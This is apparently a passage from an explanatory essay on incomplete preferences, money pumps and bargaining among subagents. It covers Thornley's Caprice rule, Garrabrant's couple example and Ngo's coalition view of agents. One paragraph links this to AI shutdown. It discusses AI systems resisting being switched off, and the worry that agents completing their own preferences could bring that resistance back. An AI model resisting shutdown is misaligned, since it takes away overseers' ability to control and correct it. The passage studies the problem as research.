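Thornley replies to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument assumes a short-sighted veto. John and David reject any swap that immediately makes one of them worse off, even if a better swap will follow. Thornley instead proposes a rule called Caprice, under which the agent compares whole sequences of trades, rules out any sequence that is worse than another for one subagent and no better for the rest, and chooses arbitrarily among those that remain. If the pair has mushroom and knows that offers of anchovy and then pepperoni are coming, it won't end up with mushroom,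 because both subagents prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The pair doesn't need a contract to do this, and it can still lack a preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

Thornley's related rule for avoiding losses is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Suppose an agent gives up a perfect Fabergé egg for the wedding album and can then swap the album for a chipped egg. It can't compare the album with either egg, so without the rule it might end up with the chipped egg when it could have kept the perfect one. With the rule, it keeps the album, which doesn't go against its preferences because it never preferred the chipped egg to the album.

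Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which offers are coming. Thornley answers that an agent can treat an uncertain future offer as a gamble and compare gambles instead. If the agent doesn't foresee an offer at all, it won't know it missed anything, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

Someone else could still have a reason to change them, such as a designer who sees the losses and adjusts a short-sighted agent. Thornley shows that completing the agent's preferences does not always help even then. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing A means missing an improved version of A, and in the other, choosing B means missing an improved version of B. If the agent chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of missing an improvement is

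$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5,$$

whatever the designer makes $p$. Wentworth suspects that such examples work only because they leave out most of the trades that a larger world would offer.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves that an agent using a rule similar to Caprice can avoid choosing a plan that is worse than another available one. A remaining worry is that the agent will gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen likens the agent to a mule that has no preference ranking between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking, an observer can predict which one it will reach, but its choice was still arbitrary. Petersen also proves that when unexpected options appear, some arbitrary choices always remain. Wentworth replies that the rule only makes the agent's preferences complete at the start instead of gradually, since the agent then follows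 its chosen plan as if it had complete preferences.

The dispute matters for AI safety because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down. A system with no preference between running for a longer or shorter time would have no reason to spend resources on changing when it is switched off. If such systems tend to complete their own preferences, this protection may not last.

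For internal markets, the disagreement is partly about who does the planning. Caprice requires a planner that can compare whole sequences of actions from every subagent's point of view, while a bidder in a control auction considers only its own profit. Contracts require a way to enforce promises, which is easier inside one machine than between people. Most of the designs described so far have neither such a planner nor a way to enforce promises. Their subagents can bid or bet but can't promise to give up future control, so the auction rules won't make the agent's preferences complete.

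Even where subagents can make contracts, they may fail to agree because they hide what a deal is worth to them or expect different offers. Some choices also can't be made up for by later ones. For example, if two people on a desert island expect a rescue boat with one seat, neither will sign a contract that gives the other the seat.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

A group that can compare every pair of options may still fail to maximise expected utility. Under Harsanyi's theorem, which Mongin (1994) examines in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, a group that maximises expected utility and respects its members' unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Nash bargaining maximises a product instead, which can violate the independence axiom. Under that axiom, an agent that prefers B to A should also prefer an 80% chance of C with B as the fallback to the same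 gamble with A as the fallback.

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. He also has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like best. The utilities below are illustrative.

| | Wife | Husband | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 5 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Boston | 3 | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 3.4 | 8.4 | 28.6 | 11.8 |
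| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 3.0 | 9.0 | 27.0 | 12.0 |

The product favours Boston if California is impossible, but favours Atlanta as the fallback if there is an 80% chance of California. With that chance, the husband already expects to do well, so the couple gives more weight to the wife's wishes in the remaining 20% of cases. The sum favours Boston both times, as the axiom requires.

This seems to expose the couple to a money pump. If the job falls through, an outsider could offer to change their destination from Atlanta to Boston for a small fee. If they considered only the two cities, they would pay for a change they could have planned for free. Garrabrant answers that they should refuse and follow the policy they chose before they knew about the job. Their idea of fairness takes into account how well the husband would have done in California, even though he did not get to go.

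The same kind of bargaining can favour tossing a coin. If the robot has one trip to make and must either clean or explore, each option gives one subagent a utility of 1 and the other 0. Either choice has a Nash product of zero, while a coin toss gives each an expected 0.5 and a product of 0.25. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible results.

One objection is that these outcomes are badly described. "Boston after losing the California job" could count as a different outcome from "Boston when there was never a job", with a different utility. The couple could then maximise expected utility after all. But if an outcome can include everything that might have happened instead, the axiom rules out much less.

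Another objection is that the husband could pay the wife to accept Boston, leaving both better off than under the Atlanta policy. Garrabrant's example assumes that no such payment is practical. Such payments are often practical in an internal market, because one subagent can pay another in coins that the recipient can later use to buy control.

Some critics accept that the couple may have good reasons for their rule but deny that it expresses a preference. They call it a decision procedure, a practical compromise between people with their own preferences. On this view, Harsanyi's theorem shows that a group has preferences in the full sense only if it maximises a weighted sum. Garrabrant asks why a person can have preferences if a couple can't, since a person may also have competing desires. For predicting an agent, whether we call its rule a "preference" matters less than whether it will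 keep to its earlier policy when one of its parts would gain by breaking it.

### Bargaining over procedures

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that intelligent agents may be better understood as coalitions of subagents than as maximisers of one utility function. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, an agent they form to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities will either give all the cake to one of them or be indifferent to how it is split. They could toss a coin to decide whose utility to maximise, but the loser would then want to back out. Maximising a weighted sum also gives each of them a reason to lie about their utilities.

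Ngo therefore expects subagents to bargain over a procedure in which each does best by following the rules. A simple example is letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. A procedure can also handle situations that nobody considered during the bargaining, whereas a complete policy would have to specify every choice in advance.

The agent Ngo sketches would use a different method for each part of a decision:

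- **Prediction markets** would combine the subagents' beliefs.
- **Auctions** similar to a BRIA's would choose which plan to carry out.
- **Voting** would settle which goals to judge plans by, because no later observation can show that a goal was correct.

For the vote, Ngo suggests choosing one ballot at random, so that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. This encourages subagents to agree on compromises before the vote, though Ngo notes that it also encourages them to start with extreme demands.

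Critics reply that ideal bargainers would still end up maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. If cake is sometimes easier to provide for Alice and sometimes for Bob, an agent that always serves whoever is easier to provide for can give both more on average than an even split. And if a deal doesn't maximise any weighted sum, even after an initial coin toss, another deal would be better for both. Ngo accepts much of this for ideal bargaining but answers that real parties would exaggerate what they were giving up, and that whoever stopped getting cake would break the agreement.

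Ngo calls the theory vague and tentative, and it does not yet include a proof that bargaining would lead to this combination of methods. Like Critch's argument, the theory is less persuasive for a robot whose designer knows every subagent's goals and can choose the weights directly. Ngo's concerns apply more strongly to an agent whose subagents emerged through learning, because its designer may not know their goals and would have to rely on how they bid, bet and vote.
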